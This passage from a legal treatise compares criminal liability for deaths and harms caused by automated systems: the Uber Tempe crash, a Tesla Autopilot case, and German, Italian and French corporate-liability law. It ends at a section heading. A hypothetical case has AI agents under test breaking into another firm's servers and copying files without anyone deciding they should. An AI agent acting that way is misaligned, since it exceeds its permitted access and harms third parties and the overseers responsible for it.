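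Compliance with a standard is good evidence of care, but it is not conclusive. A standard reflects what its drafters knew when they adopted it, and an engineer who has since seen the system fail to detect pedestrians knows more. Breaking a standard helps the prosecution, which must still show that compliance would have prevented the death. In France, whether a binding rule exists can decide the case against a manager who caused a death only indirectly, because without one the prosecutor has to prove a particularly serious fault.

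Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts also infer human fault from the system's design, an idea they develop mainly for civil cases. They would treat its safeguards as a sign of how much care its makers took, which seems reasonable because people chose those safeguards. They would also treat the system's predictions as a proxy for foresight, which suits a criminal trial less well. Uber's software tracked a pedestrian for more than five seconds before the car hit her, but this does not show what any engineer foresaw.

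### The Uber test car in Tempe

The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, never as a pedestrian, and did not predict her path. It identified the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and to rely on the safety driver instead. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking down for about five seconds and looked up about one second before the impact.

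The evidence against Vasquez was strong. Records from the streaming service Hulu showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. Police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg, according to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022). The NTSB agreed that such a driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood. In Arizona a victim's own negligence is no defence to negligent homicide, though vLex's *§ 6.4 Homicide* notes that a jury may consider it in deciding whether the accused was criminally negligent.

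A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and she faced four to eight years in prison. Her lawyers said that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber staff on her work phone while the show played on her other phone, on the passenger seat. No jury decided between the two accounts, because Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

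Endangerment requires recklessness, according to the model jury instruction in the State Bar of Arizona's *Endangerment* (2021), so by pleading guilty Vasquez admitted a more culpable state of mind than the original charge required. But the offence requires only that she put someone at substantial risk. The conviction therefore did not settle whether her inattention had legally caused the death, or how much Uber's decisions had contributed.

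Prosecutors had cleared Uber four years earlier. Maricopa County had once worked with the company on a public safety campaign, so it passed the file to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). Yavapai's chief prosecutor replied that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation", but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). The letter recommends an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat should have seen, because the video of the collision was probably inaccurate. It does not discuss individual managers or engineers, and no prosecutor charged any of them.

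There was evidence about Uber's conduct to consider. The company had disabled Volvo's own emergency braking, which would have prevented the crash in 17 of the 20 scenarios Volvo later tested. In autumn 2017 it had cut the staff in each car from two to one, though it denies that cost was a factor. Wired reports that Uber caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018, and the NTSB found that the company had rarely used its cameras to check on them.

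Five days before the crash, operations manager Robbie Miller emailed a safety warning to the head of the self-driving division, other executives and company lawyers, according to *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018). Miller complained that drivers were poorly trained and cars were frequently damaged, and he wanted a second person back in each car.

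This email resembles the warning in the car case but would have been weaker evidence. It was about staffing, training and fleet size, not a failure to recognise people crossing at night, and its recipients had only five days to act. A prosecutor would have had to identify a particular manager whose decisions fell grossly below reasonable care. Arizona then had no safety-focused approval process for such tests, so there were few written standards for judging those decisions.

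### A Tesla on Autopilot

Unlike Vasquez, who was doing a job that her employer had designed, the defendant in the Los Angeles case, Kevin Aziz Riad, was a private motorist using a product. He was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that steers and controls speed but leaves the driver responsible. In December 2019 the car came off a freeway in the suburb of Gardena at about 74 miles an hour, ran a red light and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged Aziz Riad with vehicular manslaughter, in what NHPR describes as apparently the first felony case against a motorist using a partly automated driving system.

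At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that the car's sensors had registered a hand on the steering wheel. The data also showed that nobody had braked in the six minutes before the crash. Riad pleaded no contest, which in California leads to a conviction without an admission of guilt, and received two years' probation in 2023.

A driver using Autopilot still has a legal duty to watch the road and stop at red lights, even though a hand on the wheel may satisfy the car's attention check. The prosecution could therefore treat the case much like any other fatal crash. But France and the United Kingdom have passed laws that shield the user from criminal liability while a system approved to drive without supervision is driving.

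### Aschaffenburg and permitted risk

In 2012 a driver near Aschaffenburg, in Bavaria, had a stroke and lost consciousness at the wheel. His car would probably have left the road and come to a stop, but its lane-keeping system steered it back onto the road. It continued into a built-up area and killed a young woman and her child. Nobody at the manufacturer stood trial, and the driver had committed no crime, because an unconscious person does not act in the sense that criminal law requires.

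German lawyers, notably the criminal-law scholar Eric Hilgendorf, use the case to illustrate permitted risk (*erlaubtes Risiko*). Under this doctrine, society accepts some danger from useful activities such as driving, and people who take all the precautions required of them are not negligent if the remaining danger leads to a death. The two victims would probably have lived without the engineers' lane-keeping system, and it is foreseeable that some driver will one day lose consciousness while using it. But lane-keeping assistance prevents accidents, and the engineers had no duty to withhold it just because it might occasionally cause one.

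Sachoulidou stresses that the permission depends on keeping up with the state of the art. An accident can therefore narrow the permission. Once manufacturers knew that lane-keeping could carry an unconscious driver into a town, they had reason to look for a remedy. Some later cars slow down and stop if the driver does not respond. An engineer who left out such a function today, when it was readily available, would find it harder to rely on the doctrine.

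A developer may also argue that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. That is a good reason to allow the cars on the road, but it does not excuse a known defect that the developer could reasonably correct. A surgeon with an excellent record is still negligent if he operates with an instrument he knows is broken.

Sachoulidou points out that under this doctrine victims may have to tolerate some harm without redress, and that legislators must decide how much risk is acceptable before AI systems have become an ordinary part of life. English and American courts make a similar choice, without using the German term, when they decide whether a risk was reasonable or justified.

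### Does the nearest human take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on a human who had little control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

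The Tempe crash fits this description well. Vasquez had driven the same loop more than 70 times, and in 39 minutes on the road that night the car had prompted her to take over once, for a few seconds. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. The industry already knew about this tendency. Wired reports that in 2013 Google had employees test self-driving cars on their commutes, with instructions to watch the road, and ended the experiment within weeks because the employees typed on their phones and even fell asleep.

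But Vasquez had accepted the task of supervising. Uber had trained and paid her to do it, and she knew that the rules forbade using a phone. Sachoulidou cites the Greek scholar Maria Kaiafa-Gbandi, who argues that people who agree to supervise a system should remain liable if the law gives them a duty to intervene. Sachoulidou adds that they must also have had meaningful control over what followed.

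Accepting a job does not make someone able to pay attention for longer than humans can. Janneke de Snaijer explains in Gless and Whalen-Bridge's collection that under Swiss law, a surgeon who does not know how to use a robot must not operate with it, but the law does not demand superhuman performance from anyone. It would be unfair to convict a safety driver whose mind wandered after hours of uneventful driving. Choosing to watch television is different, and convicting Vasquez was fair if the prosecution's account was right.

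Elish's argument applies more strongly to the people prosecutors did not charge. Several people can be guilty of negligently causing the same death, and Vasquez's guilt would not have reduced anyone else's. Swiss and German law let colleagues who share a task rely on each other to be careful, unless they have reason to expect a failure. Managers who had already caught 18 safety drivers using their phones had such a reason. An operator cannot yet rely on the machine in this way. De Snaijer concludes that surgeons answer for their robots' mistakes because the principle currently covers only reliance on humans, and proposes extending it to certified robots.

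### The engineer, the team leader and the executive

Suppose in the car case an engineer wrote the software that recognises pedestrians, found in testing that it misses people crossing in the dark, and sent a written warning to the team leader. The engineer is unlikely to be guilty in any of these countries. If the original work was careful, the flaw was part of the permitted risk until someone discovered it. The engineer then reported it and had no authority to take the cars off the road.

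The same reasoning applies if the team leader passed the warning on. In the second version of the case, the team leader did not pass it on, and foreseeability is easy to prove because the warning described both the kind of victim and the circumstances. The degree of fault depends on the reason. A team leader who overlooked the warning among hundreds of messages may be negligent in Germany, but probably not grossly negligent in England. One who understood it and withheld it to avoid delaying a launch could be guilty of manslaughter in England, or of reckless manslaughter in Arizona.

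Causation is harder to prove, because the team leader could not order the fix and the prosecutor has to show what the executive would have done if warned. A German court faced a similar question after the roof of an ice rink in Bad Reichenhall collapsed in 2006 and killed 15 people. It acquitted an engineer who had inspected the building, partly because it was not convinced that the town would have acted on a proper warning. The Federal Court of Justice overturned that acquittal in 2010, but a second trial also ended in acquittal. The team leader's lawyer could argue that the executive would have postponed the fix anyway, as happened in the first version of the case.

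The executive who read the warning has the weakest defence of the three. A prosecutor can avoid much of the dispute over whether the fix would have saved this pedestrian by focusing on the decision to keep the cars running after dark. The company could have suspended night driving the day the warning arrived, and the car would then not have been on that road.

The defence could also argue that the cars stopped for almost everyone, so the risk on any one night was small. But courts weigh the likelihood of harm against its severity and the reason for taking the risk, and postponing an expense of 0.15 per cent of turnover is a poor reason. A German court would probably convict the executive of negligent homicide at least. An English prosecutor would have a good case for gross negligence manslaughter, and in Arizona the warning would support a charge of reckless manslaughter.

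In the second version, the executive knew nothing. In England, *Rose* would probably prevent a conviction, because a warning the executive never saw cannot make the risk obvious. In Arizona, the prosecutor would have to show that, even without the warning, failing to perceive the danger was a gross deviation from reasonable care. A German prosecutor could investigate whether the executive had neglected to set up a way for such warnings to reach senior management, which raises the separate question of liability that comes with a senior position. Otherwise, the team leader is the only plausible individual defendant, and the case against the team leader may fail on causation.

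## Penalising a company that cannot commit a crime: Germany and Italy

German and Italian law both start from the principle that guilt is personal. In the car case, a German court could convict the executive of negligent homicide but not the company, because German law does not recognise crimes by companies. The prosecutor could only seek a corporate fine against the company. Companies cannot commit crimes under Italian law either, but Italy tries them in its criminal courts under a separate statute.

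### The objection from guilt

German courts may punish only the guilty, and guilt (*Schuld*) means more than having caused harm. *Germany Set to Quadruple Maximum Corporate Fines and Codify Statutory Sentencing Criteria* (Albrecht vom Kolke, Good and colleagues) explains that companies are excluded because guilt requires the ability to recognise that one's conduct is wrong and to act on that understanding, which a legal person lacks. The Federal Court of Justice reasoned similarly in 1952, when it held that people deserve blame because they can decide freely between right and wrong. The Federal Constitutional Court derives the requirement of guilt from the guarantee of human dignity, which parliament cannot abolish even by amending the constitution, so the objection to punishing companies does not depend on whether such punishment would be useful.

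Franz von Liszt, a leading criminal-law scholar around 1900, replied that whoever can make contracts can also make fraudulent ones. The law already treats companies as able to own property and to make and break promises through the people who act for them. This is a good answer to the claim that a company cannot act, but a weaker one to the claim that it cannot deserve blame, because a party can break a contract without being morally at fault.

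In the 1980s, Klaus Tiedemann argued that a company is guilty of an offence if it failed to take the organisational precautions that would have prevented it. Critics respond that people organise companies, so the fault is still theirs. But a company can become badly organised over many years under successive managers, none of whom did anything seriously wrong. A reporting system that loses safety warnings could easily develop this way, and Tiedemann's account then describes the fault better than blaming one manager would.

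If the guilt principle protects human dignity, it protects only human beings, because a company has no dignity to violate. In 1966 the German Constitutional Court applied the principle to a penalty on a publishing company and held that the relevant guilt was that of the people responsible for acting on its behalf. On this reasoning, the constitution would probably allow parliament to introduce corporate punishment.

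The objection would also rule out Germany's regulatory fines on companies, because these presuppose blame as well. Section 1 of the Act on Regulatory Offences defines such an offence as an unlawful and blameworthy act. The upper house (Bundesrat) described regulatory fines as *schuldangemessen*, meaning proportionate to guilt, in comments that the federal government passed on to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2026). Defenders of the German position answer that such a fine only reminds people of their duties and carries no moral censure. That is convincing for a parking ticket, but much less so when a prosecutor orders a car maker to pay a billion euros over a fraud that was front-page news around the world. The European Court of Human Rights gave the "regulatory" label little weight in *Öztürk* (1984). It held that Abdulbaki Öztürk, a Turkish national living in Germany who was accused of a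 regulatory offence after a traffic accident, was entitled to a free interpreter, as a defendant in a criminal trial would be.

### The Corporate Sanctions Act

The most ambitious recent attempt to change the system was the Corporate Sanctions Act (*Verbandssanktionengesetz*), which the government adopted as a bill in June 2020. It avoided the word "punishment" but would have come close to corporate criminal law. A company would have been responsible for crimes by its leaders, and for crimes by anyone else conducting its business that its leaders could have prevented or made much harder with reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would have had to investigate companies. For companies with an annual turnover above 100 million euros, the maximum monetary sanction would have been 10 per cent of turnover for intentional crimes and 5 per cent for negligent ones.

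The bill also offered a large reduction in penalties to companies that investigated themselves and shared the results. To qualify, a company would have had to keep the investigation separate from its criminal defence, a condition many defence lawyers and business associations disliked. According to *Effectiveness becomes law*, a commentary by the consultancy Pohlmann & Company, politicians discussed the project over two legislative terms before it failed. Some of the opposition rested on the objection that a company cannot be guilty, but much of the dispute was about cost, the size of the penalties and how far companies should have to help prosecutors.

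### Section 30: an offence by someone in a leading position

Germany's existing fine for companies, under section 30 of the Act on Regulatory Offences, is a form of derivative liability. The authorities can impose it only if a person in a leading position committed a crime or regulatory offence that breached a duty of the company, enriched the company or was meant to enrich it.

The leading people include members of the company's governing bodies, senior employees with authority to represent it, and anyone else responsible for running the business, including those who supervise or control it from a leading position. Powers matter more than title, so a division head with real decision-making power would normally qualify, while a team leader who passes reports upwards would normally not.

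The authorities can fine the company in separate proceedings without first convicting or even charging the leading person. The courts accept that nobody has to identify which leader committed the offence if it is certain that one of them did. This helps with the problem of many hands: if the minutes show that the management board discussed the warning and decided to wait, the company might still be fined even if it is unclear how each member voted. But a prosecutor still has to prove that some leading person fulfilled every element of an offence, including the mental element.

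### Section 130: a failure to supervise

Most offences in a large company are committed lower in the hierarchy. Section 130 addresses these by making inadequate supervision a separate offence. The owner of a business commits it by intentionally or negligently failing to take the supervisory measures needed to prevent breaches of the owner's duties, where those breaches carry a criminal penalty or a fine. If the owner is a company, another provision of the Act transfers the duty to its directors and the managers who run it.

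Poor supervision is punishable only if someone actually committed such a breach and proper supervision could have prevented it or made it much harder. The manager's failure then counts as an offence by a leading person, so the company can be fined under section 30.

Prosecutors need only show that better supervision would have made the breach "much harder", not that it would certainly have prevented it. For example, they could show that a particular employee would have found it considerably more difficult to suppress a warning if a rule had sent every warning about deaths to two people. The section also mentions the appointment, careful selection and monitoring of supervisors, so a board cannot discharge its duty just by naming a head of safety.

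Section 130 moves German law some way towards organisational fault, because it targets how managers ran the company. But it still requires a person who breached a duty and a person who should have prevented the breach.

### Discretion, and the removal of profits

German prosecutors must normally pursue crimes when they have enough evidence, but they may choose whether to pursue regulatory offences. In the car case, they would have to investigate the executive but could choose not to pursue the company. Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues describe the results as uncertain and uneven, partly because the Act gives prosecutors no criteria for calculating a company's fine.

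The punitive part of the fine is currently limited to 10 million euros if the leading person's crime was intentional and 5 million if it was negligent. The authorities can also take whatever the company gained from the offence, either by increasing the fine, above the cap if necessary, or through a separate forfeiture order. In the largest cases, these gains have made up nearly all of the money taken.

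In 2018 the Braunschweig prosecutor ordered Volkswagen to pay a billion euros over manipulated diesel emissions. According to Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues, 5 million of this was the fine, the statutory maximum for a negligent failure to supervise, and the other 995 million was to remove the company's economic benefit. Audi paid 800 million euros later that year, of which 5 million was again the fine. In the Siemens bribery case of 2008, when the caps were a tenth of what they are now, only 250,000 euros of the 395 million was punitive. Vom Kolke and colleagues see this practice as a workaround, in which the amount of profit to be removed often resembled the outcome of a negotiation.

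The method works when the offence was profitable. Volkswagen had sold millions of cars with the manipulated engines, so there was a large benefit to remove. Many AI accidents would bring the company almost nothing, so the capped part would be nearly the whole penalty. An agent that accidentally accesses a stranger's server may produce no revenue, and a car that kills a pedestrian costs its maker money.

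### The 2026 bill

The government is now trying to raise the caps less conspicuously, through a bill whose full title mentions environmental crime and court fees but not companies (Bundesregierung, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Strafrechts*, 2026). An EU directive on environmental crime required Germany to provide for heavier corporate penalties in that field by 21 May 2026. The directive lets member states choose between a percentage of turnover and a fixed sum, set at 5 per cent and 40 million euros for the most serious offences. The government chose the fixed sum and decided to apply it to all crimes by leading people, from bribery to negligent homicide.

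For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum punitive fines compare as follows.

| | Intentional crime by a leading person | Negligent crime by a leading person |
|---|---|---|
| Current law | €10 million | €5 million |
| 2026 bill | €40 million | €20 million |
| Failed Corporate Sanctions Act | €2 billion | €1 billion |

SZA's *Reform of Corporate Fines* (2026), a law firm's client note, adds that if the leading person committed only a regulatory offence, the maximum for that offence continues to apply. This matters for AI cases because a failure to supervise is a regulatory offence. The Act multiplies the individual maximum of one million euros by ten, so the current maximum for a company is 10 million euros, or 5 million if the failure was negligent. Unless parliament also raises that maximum, a company could face up to 20 million euros for a director's own negligence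 but only up to 5 million for the director's negligent supervision of someone else.

The bill would also introduce the first statutory criteria for setting the fine. Prosecutors and courts would have to consider the gravity and duration of the offence, the offender's motives, the company's earlier offences, its size and earnings, and what it did to prevent, uncover and repair the harm. Part of this codifies existing practice. In a 2017 case about an arms manufacturer, the Federal Court of Justice held that a court setting a fine should consider whether the company had an effective compliance programme and whether it improved its rules afterwards.

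A compliance programme would reduce the fine only if the company could show that it worked. According to SZA, the government's explanatory memorandum rejects mere "paper compliance", and rules that serve to hide offences could increase the fine. For an AI developer, the obvious test would be what it did after staff recorded an incident. A detailed policy on testing dangerous agents would count for little if the company had logged an earlier break-in and left the test environment unchanged.

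The bill is not yet law, according to the latest available account. BRAK (2026), the federal bar association, notes that the justice ministry published a first draft in October 2025 and that the cabinet adopted a revised version on 29 April 2026. The Bundestag held the first reading on 11 June and a committee hearing on 6 July. Albrecht vom Kolke and colleagues had expected the bill to pass before the summer recess, but on 31 August SZA still described it as a draft whose final content and starting date were undecided. Even if the bill passes, the higher caps could not apply to offences that ended before they came into force.

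The remaining disagreement is mostly about compliance. The Bundesrat wanted appropriate compliance measures to be a separate factor that must count in the company's favour, and wanted section 130 to list five basic elements of such measures. The government rejected both ideas in June. The Deutscher Anwaltverein's *Grundsätzliche Unterstützung der vorgeschlagenen OWiG-Reform* (2026), the German Bar Association's entry in the lobbying register, broadly supports the reform but also argues for naming guidelines, training, controls and internal investigations as reasons for a lower fine. Rettenmaier, in a written opinion for the hearing, was more critical and objected to the higher caps and to a planned change in the limitation rules for section 130.

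The request for a list is reasonable, because section 130 requires "necessary" supervision without explaining what this involves, and there is little settled practice for supervising people who build and test AI systems. But any fixed list would be general, and a company could satisfy it with training courses and guidelines while still ignoring its incident reports. The government's approach gives companies less certainty but makes such evasion harder.

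### The car case in Germany

The executive who read the warning and postponed the fix holds a leading position, and negligent homicide is a crime. The company also plainly has a duty to keep cars that cannot detect pedestrians off the road at night. Section 30 therefore applies directly, with a maximum fine of 5 million euros, equal to a little more than two hours of the company's revenue. Under the bill, the maximum would be 20 million. If a court found that the executive had accepted that someone might die, the crime would be intentional, and the maximum would be 10 million under current law and 40 million under the bill.

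Removing the company's benefit would add little to the fine. The executive only postponed the 30 million euro expense, so the company mainly gained the use of the money for a time. At an assumed interest rate of 5 per cent, a six-month delay is worth 750,000 euros. A prosecutor might also try to claim the earnings from night journeys made after the warning, but would have to show that the company obtained them through the offence, which was the killing of one pedestrian on one journey. The size of the fine would therefore depend mainly on the cap.

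In the second version no executive saw the warning, and the team leader who withheld it probably does not hold a leading position, so the prosecutor would turn to section 130. The breach would be the team leader's negligent homicide, and the failure to supervise would be the lack of a reliable way to get such warnings to someone who could stop the cars. This argument is strong because a company running driverless cars can expect warnings about deaths and can easily arrange for more than one person to see them.

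Section 130 requires the underlying breach to be complete. If the team leader's lawyer successfully argues that the executive would have done nothing anyway, the team leader has not committed negligent homicide, and the prosecutor cannot use that offence as the breach. The prosecutor could instead look for a breach that does not require a death. German rules on autonomous vehicles impose duties on manufacturers and operators, some backed by fines. If the team leader's silence led to a breach of one of those duties, the prosecutor could rely on that breach without proving what the executive would have done.

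### When software did the act

In the agent case, the investigation would begin with the people who decided to continue testing after the first break-in. If one of them held a leading position and accepted that the agents might enter another firm's servers, that person committed the German hacking offence and section 30 applies. If an ordinary employee accepted that possibility, section 130 could apply, provided that better supervision would have made the offence much harder. Opinions differ on whether section 130 covers only duties that come with running a business or also duties that bind everyone, such as the duty not to break into computers. The common view is that a general duty counts if it is closely connected with the business, as it is for a company that builds agents able to hack.

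But on the facts so far, nobody clearly accepted the break-in, so the prosecutor would need to argue that the agents' own act is the breach that section 130 requires.

Section 130 requires that a breach occur but does not expressly require that an employee commit it. Lawyers generally accept that an outsider working for the business can commit the breach, that the authorities need not identify the person, and that the person need not be personally blameworthy. A prosecutor could argue that an AI agent doing the company's work can commit the breach too. The section's purpose supports this argument, since a company has at least as much reason to supervise software that can attack other firms as to supervise an employee.

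The argument should nevertheless fail. A person who is not to blame, for example because of a mental illness, can still intentionally carry out the act that an offence describes. Software has no intent that German law recognises, and without intent the hacking offence is incomplete, so there was no breach of a duty backed by a penalty. The German constitution also forbids courts to extend penal provisions, including those on regulatory offences, by analogy to a defendant's disadvantage. Parliament could amend the law to equate the acts of an AI system with those of an employee, but it would also have to decide what replaces the missing intent.

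This gap is narrower than it may appear. When software kills someone, the breach is the negligence of the people who released it or failed to repair it, and the software is only the means by which the harm occurred. Section 130 then applies as usual. The section fails where the law punishes only intentional conduct, as it does with computer intrusion. Raising the caps to 40 million euros would make no difference in those cases, because there would be no offence to penalise.

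If the copied files contained personal data, the company might still be fined under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows fines of up to 4 per cent of annual turnover for serious breaches. The maximum for this company would be 800 million euros. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about a German property company, the EU's Court of Justice held that an authority can impose such a fine without first attributing the breach to an identified person. The company must still have acted intentionally or negligently, and the record of the first break-in suggests negligence. It is harder to say whether the company was responsible, in the regulation's sense, for data that its agents copied without anyone deciding that they should. The question would be much easier to answer if staff found the files and kept them.

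### Italy's "administrative" liability

Like their German colleagues, Italian lawyers long held that a company cannot commit a crime, because Italy's constitution provides that criminal responsibility is personal. When treaties on corruption required the country to penalise companies, the government adopted Legislative Decree 231 of 2001 and called the new liability "administrative". Almost everything else about it resembles criminal law. The public prosecutor investigates the company, a criminal court tries it, usually together with the individual defendants, and the company has the procedural rights of an accused person. In 2014 the Joined Chambers of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, described the system as a third type of liability that combines features of administrative and criminal liability.

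The Decree covers an offence only if it was committed in the company's interest or to its advantage. The offender can be a top manager or someone working under a manager's direction. Under Article 8, the company can be liable even if nobody identifies the offender, who can be at any level. This goes further than German law on anonymous offenders. Someone must still have committed the offence with the required mental element.

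Fines are low, usually at most about 1.55 million euros for a single offence. The court chooses a number of units according to the gravity of the offence, normally between 100 and 1,000, then sets the value of each between about 258 and 1,549 euros according to the company's means. But courts also confiscate the profit, and for many offences they can suspend a licence, exclude the company from public contracts or stop part of its business. A driverless-car operator would probably fear a three-month suspension far more than the fine.

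### Whose death is on the list

A company answers only for the offences that the Decree lists. The original 2001 list was short and dealt mainly with bribery and fraud against public bodies. Parliament has since added many more offences, including computer crimes in 2008. The list does not include ordinary negligent homicide or the separate offence of killing someone on the road. Article 25-septies, added in 2007, covers negligent homicide and serious injury only if the offender broke workplace health and safety rules.

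The leading case under that article resembles the car case. In December 2007 a fire at the ThyssenKrupp steelworks in Turin killed seven workers. The company was preparing to close the plant and had put off investing in fire protection there. The courts fined it one million euros, confiscated 800,000 euros and temporarily barred it from public subsidies. Its lawyers argued that a company has no interest in its workers' deaths and gains no advantage from them. The Joined Chambers held in 2014 that the interest or advantage must lie in the careless conduct, not in the deaths, and that saving money on safety is an obvious advantage.

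The Viareggio rail disaster shows the article's limit. In June 2009 a goods train carrying liquefied gas derailed in the Tuscan town, and the explosion killed 32 people, most of them in their homes nearby. Lower courts convicted managers and held several railway companies liable because the managers had broken workplace safety rules. In 2021 the Court of Cassation rejected that reasoning. It held that the residents had died from a danger of rail traffic, which did not become a workplace risk just because railway staff also work on trains. The case against the companies under Decree 231 therefore failed.

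In Italy, a member of the public can count as the victim of a workplace offence. If scaffolding falls on a passer-by because a builder ignored safety rules, courts may apply those rules, which also protect people exposed to the site's dangers. The Morandi motorway bridge in Genoa collapsed in 2018 and killed 43 people, some of whom were working on or beneath it. The motorway operator and its maintenance company settled their Decree 231 case for about 30 million euros. Most of that sum was confiscation, in an amount roughly equal to the cost of the strengthening work that had never been done.

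### The defence of an adequate model

A company can avoid liability under Decree 231 if it had a suitable "organisational model", meaning a compliance programme designed to prevent the kind of offence that occurred. When a top manager committed the offence, the company must show that it adopted and effectively applied such a model, that it gave an independent body the power to monitor the model, that this body did its job, and that the manager got round the model by fraud. When a subordinate committed the offence, the company is liable if a failure of direction or supervision made the offence possible, and an effective model rules out such a failure.

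In Germany a good compliance programme would only reduce the fine, whereas in Italy it can remove liability completely. For years Italian courts seldom accepted this defence, because the offence itself seemed to prove that the programme had not worked. The Court of Cassation rejected that inference in 2022, when it cleared the construction company Impregilo, whose chairman and chief executive had misled investors almost twenty years earlier. It held that a court must examine whether the programme was suitable before the offence took place and whether following it would have reduced the risk of that kind of offence.

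The outcome of such a case can depend on whether the monitoring body is independent. At ThyssenKrupp, the body included the manager responsible for safety, who was in effect supervising his own work. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it asked its head of agent testing to judge whether the tests were safe.

### Italy's AI law

Italy's Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, was the first comprehensive AI law in an EU country. Its immediate criminal provisions concern people who use AI deliberately. It created an offence of spreading harmful deepfakes without the consent of the person shown, punishable by one to five years in prison. It also increased sentences where AI served as an insidious means of committing a crime, made the crime harder to defend against or worsened its consequences. These provisions do not cover the three invented cases, because nobody in them used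 AI to commit an offence. The law also did not add the deepfake offence to the Decree 231 list, so a company does not answer for it under that decree.

The more important part is an instruction to the government to write further rules by decree within twelve months, a period that ended on 10 October 2026. The decrees are supposed to create offences, including negligent ones, for people who fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The failure must create a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to the security of the state. The decrees are also supposed to clarify how individuals and companies are held responsible for AI-related offences, taking into account how much control the person actually had over the system.

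The instruction does not itself make anything a crime. Until a decree containing the new offences takes effect, prosecutors must use existing law. Holding companies liable for the new offences also requires a rule adding those offences to the Decree 231 list, since new crimes are not added automatically.

Such an offence would be a considerable change because it would not depend on an accident. A prosecutor could charge the people responsible as soon as cars with a known defect were driving at night, without having to prove that the repair would have saved a particular pedestrian. The control criterion is less clear. It should protect a safety driver who had no realistic chance to intervene, but a developer might also cite it to argue that nobody controls an autonomous agent. The better reading would include control over whether to release or run the system, which developers always have.

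### The three cases in Italy

In the car case, an Italian court could convict the executive, but the company would probably escape liability under Decree 231. The pedestrian died from a danger of road traffic, as the residents of Viareggio died from a danger of rail traffic, and nobody was working in the driverless car. There would therefore be no listed offence, so the quality of the company's organisational model would not matter. The company would probably escape liability in the second version too, even if its reporting system was hopeless.

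The result would change if the same defect had killed a company employee crossing its test track in the dark and the executive had broken workplace safety rules, because Article 25-septies would then apply. The postponed 30 million euro expense would show the company's advantage. The defence would fail because the executive had openly decided to wait rather than evading the compliance model by fraud. It is hard to justify making a company answer for that death and not for the pedestrian's when the warning and the decision were identical. The limit makes sense historically, because parliament was responding to deaths at work, but it is very badly suited to a technology that mainly endangers the public.

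Unauthorised access to a computer system is on the Italian list, which makes Italian law seem better suited to the agent case, but the offence requires intent. Conditional intent is enough, and one question the Joined Chambers suggested asking in *ThyssenKrupp* is whether the defendant would have gone ahead even if the harm had been certain. The testers would probably have stopped if they had known that the agents would break into another firm's servers, which points to negligence rather than intent. The rule on unidentified offenders does not help, because no unidentified person had the necessary intent.

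A prosecutor would have a better case if staff noticed the intrusion and let it continue, because Italian law, like French law, also punishes remaining in a protected system against the owner's will. Copied data that could improve the company's models might count as an advantage. The company would then have to defend its supervision of the tests. The offences planned under Law 132 would not necessarily fill the remaining gap, because copying files from a firm's servers does not ordinarily endanger anyone's life or safety or the security of the state.

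## Prosecuting companies under civil-law codes: France and the Netherlands

French and Dutch courts can convict a company of negligently killing a pedestrian. Neither country accepts the German objection that only human beings can be guilty, or follows Italy in limiting such convictions to deaths caused by breaches of workplace safety rules. To attribute an offence to a company, a French court has to find a senior person who acted for it, while a Dutch court asks whether it is reasonable to treat the conduct as the company's own.

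### Organs and representatives

France made companies criminally liable for certain offences in 1994, and Parliament extended this to offences in general from the end of 2005. Under article 121-2 of the Criminal Code, a company is criminally liable for offences that its organs or representatives commit on its behalf. The organs are the people and bodies that company law puts in charge, such as the chief executive and the board. Courts also treat an employee as a representative if management has delegated real authority to them over part of the business, such as safety at one factory. A team leader without such authority normally does not qualify. Running the business carelessly counts as acting on the company's behalf, so the prosecutor need not show that anyone hoped to make money.

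This is derivative liability, and the courts have wavered over how strictly to apply it. In 2006 the Court of Cassation upheld a conviction even though the lower court had not identified the person at fault, reasoning that only an organ or representative could have committed the offence. From about 2012 it again required courts to identify that person, which can be hard in a company where the decision to release a product passes through several committees.

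### How a company can be guilty when its managers are not

For unintentional offences, fault under article 121-3 depends on whether a person took normal precautions, given their duties, skills, powers and means. A driver who carelessly hits and kills someone causes the death directly, so ordinary negligence is enough for a conviction. A manager who cut the driver's training only helped create the situation in which the death occurred, so French law treats the manager as an indirect cause and requires a graver fault, either deliberately breaching a specific safety rule or exposing others to a grave and unmistakable danger.

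Parliament added this requirement in 2000, largely because prosecutors had been charging mayors over accidents in their towns. It protects only human beings. Later that year the Court of Cassation held that a company is liable for any negligence by its organs or representatives that injures someone, even if the negligence was not serious enough to convict those individuals. Suppose a factory manager forgets to renew a crane's inspection, and part of the crane falls and kills a worker. A court could acquit the manager and convict the company for the same lapse.

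This fits awkwardly with article 121-2, which requires an offence by an organ or representative. The manager in the example has committed none that a court could punish. The result is still reasonable, because Parliament wanted to spare individuals prison and disgrace for ordinary mistakes with remote consequences, and a company cannot go to prison. The distinction matters especially for AI, because engineers and managers nearly always cause harm indirectly, through a machine or its user.

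### Who answers while the car drives itself

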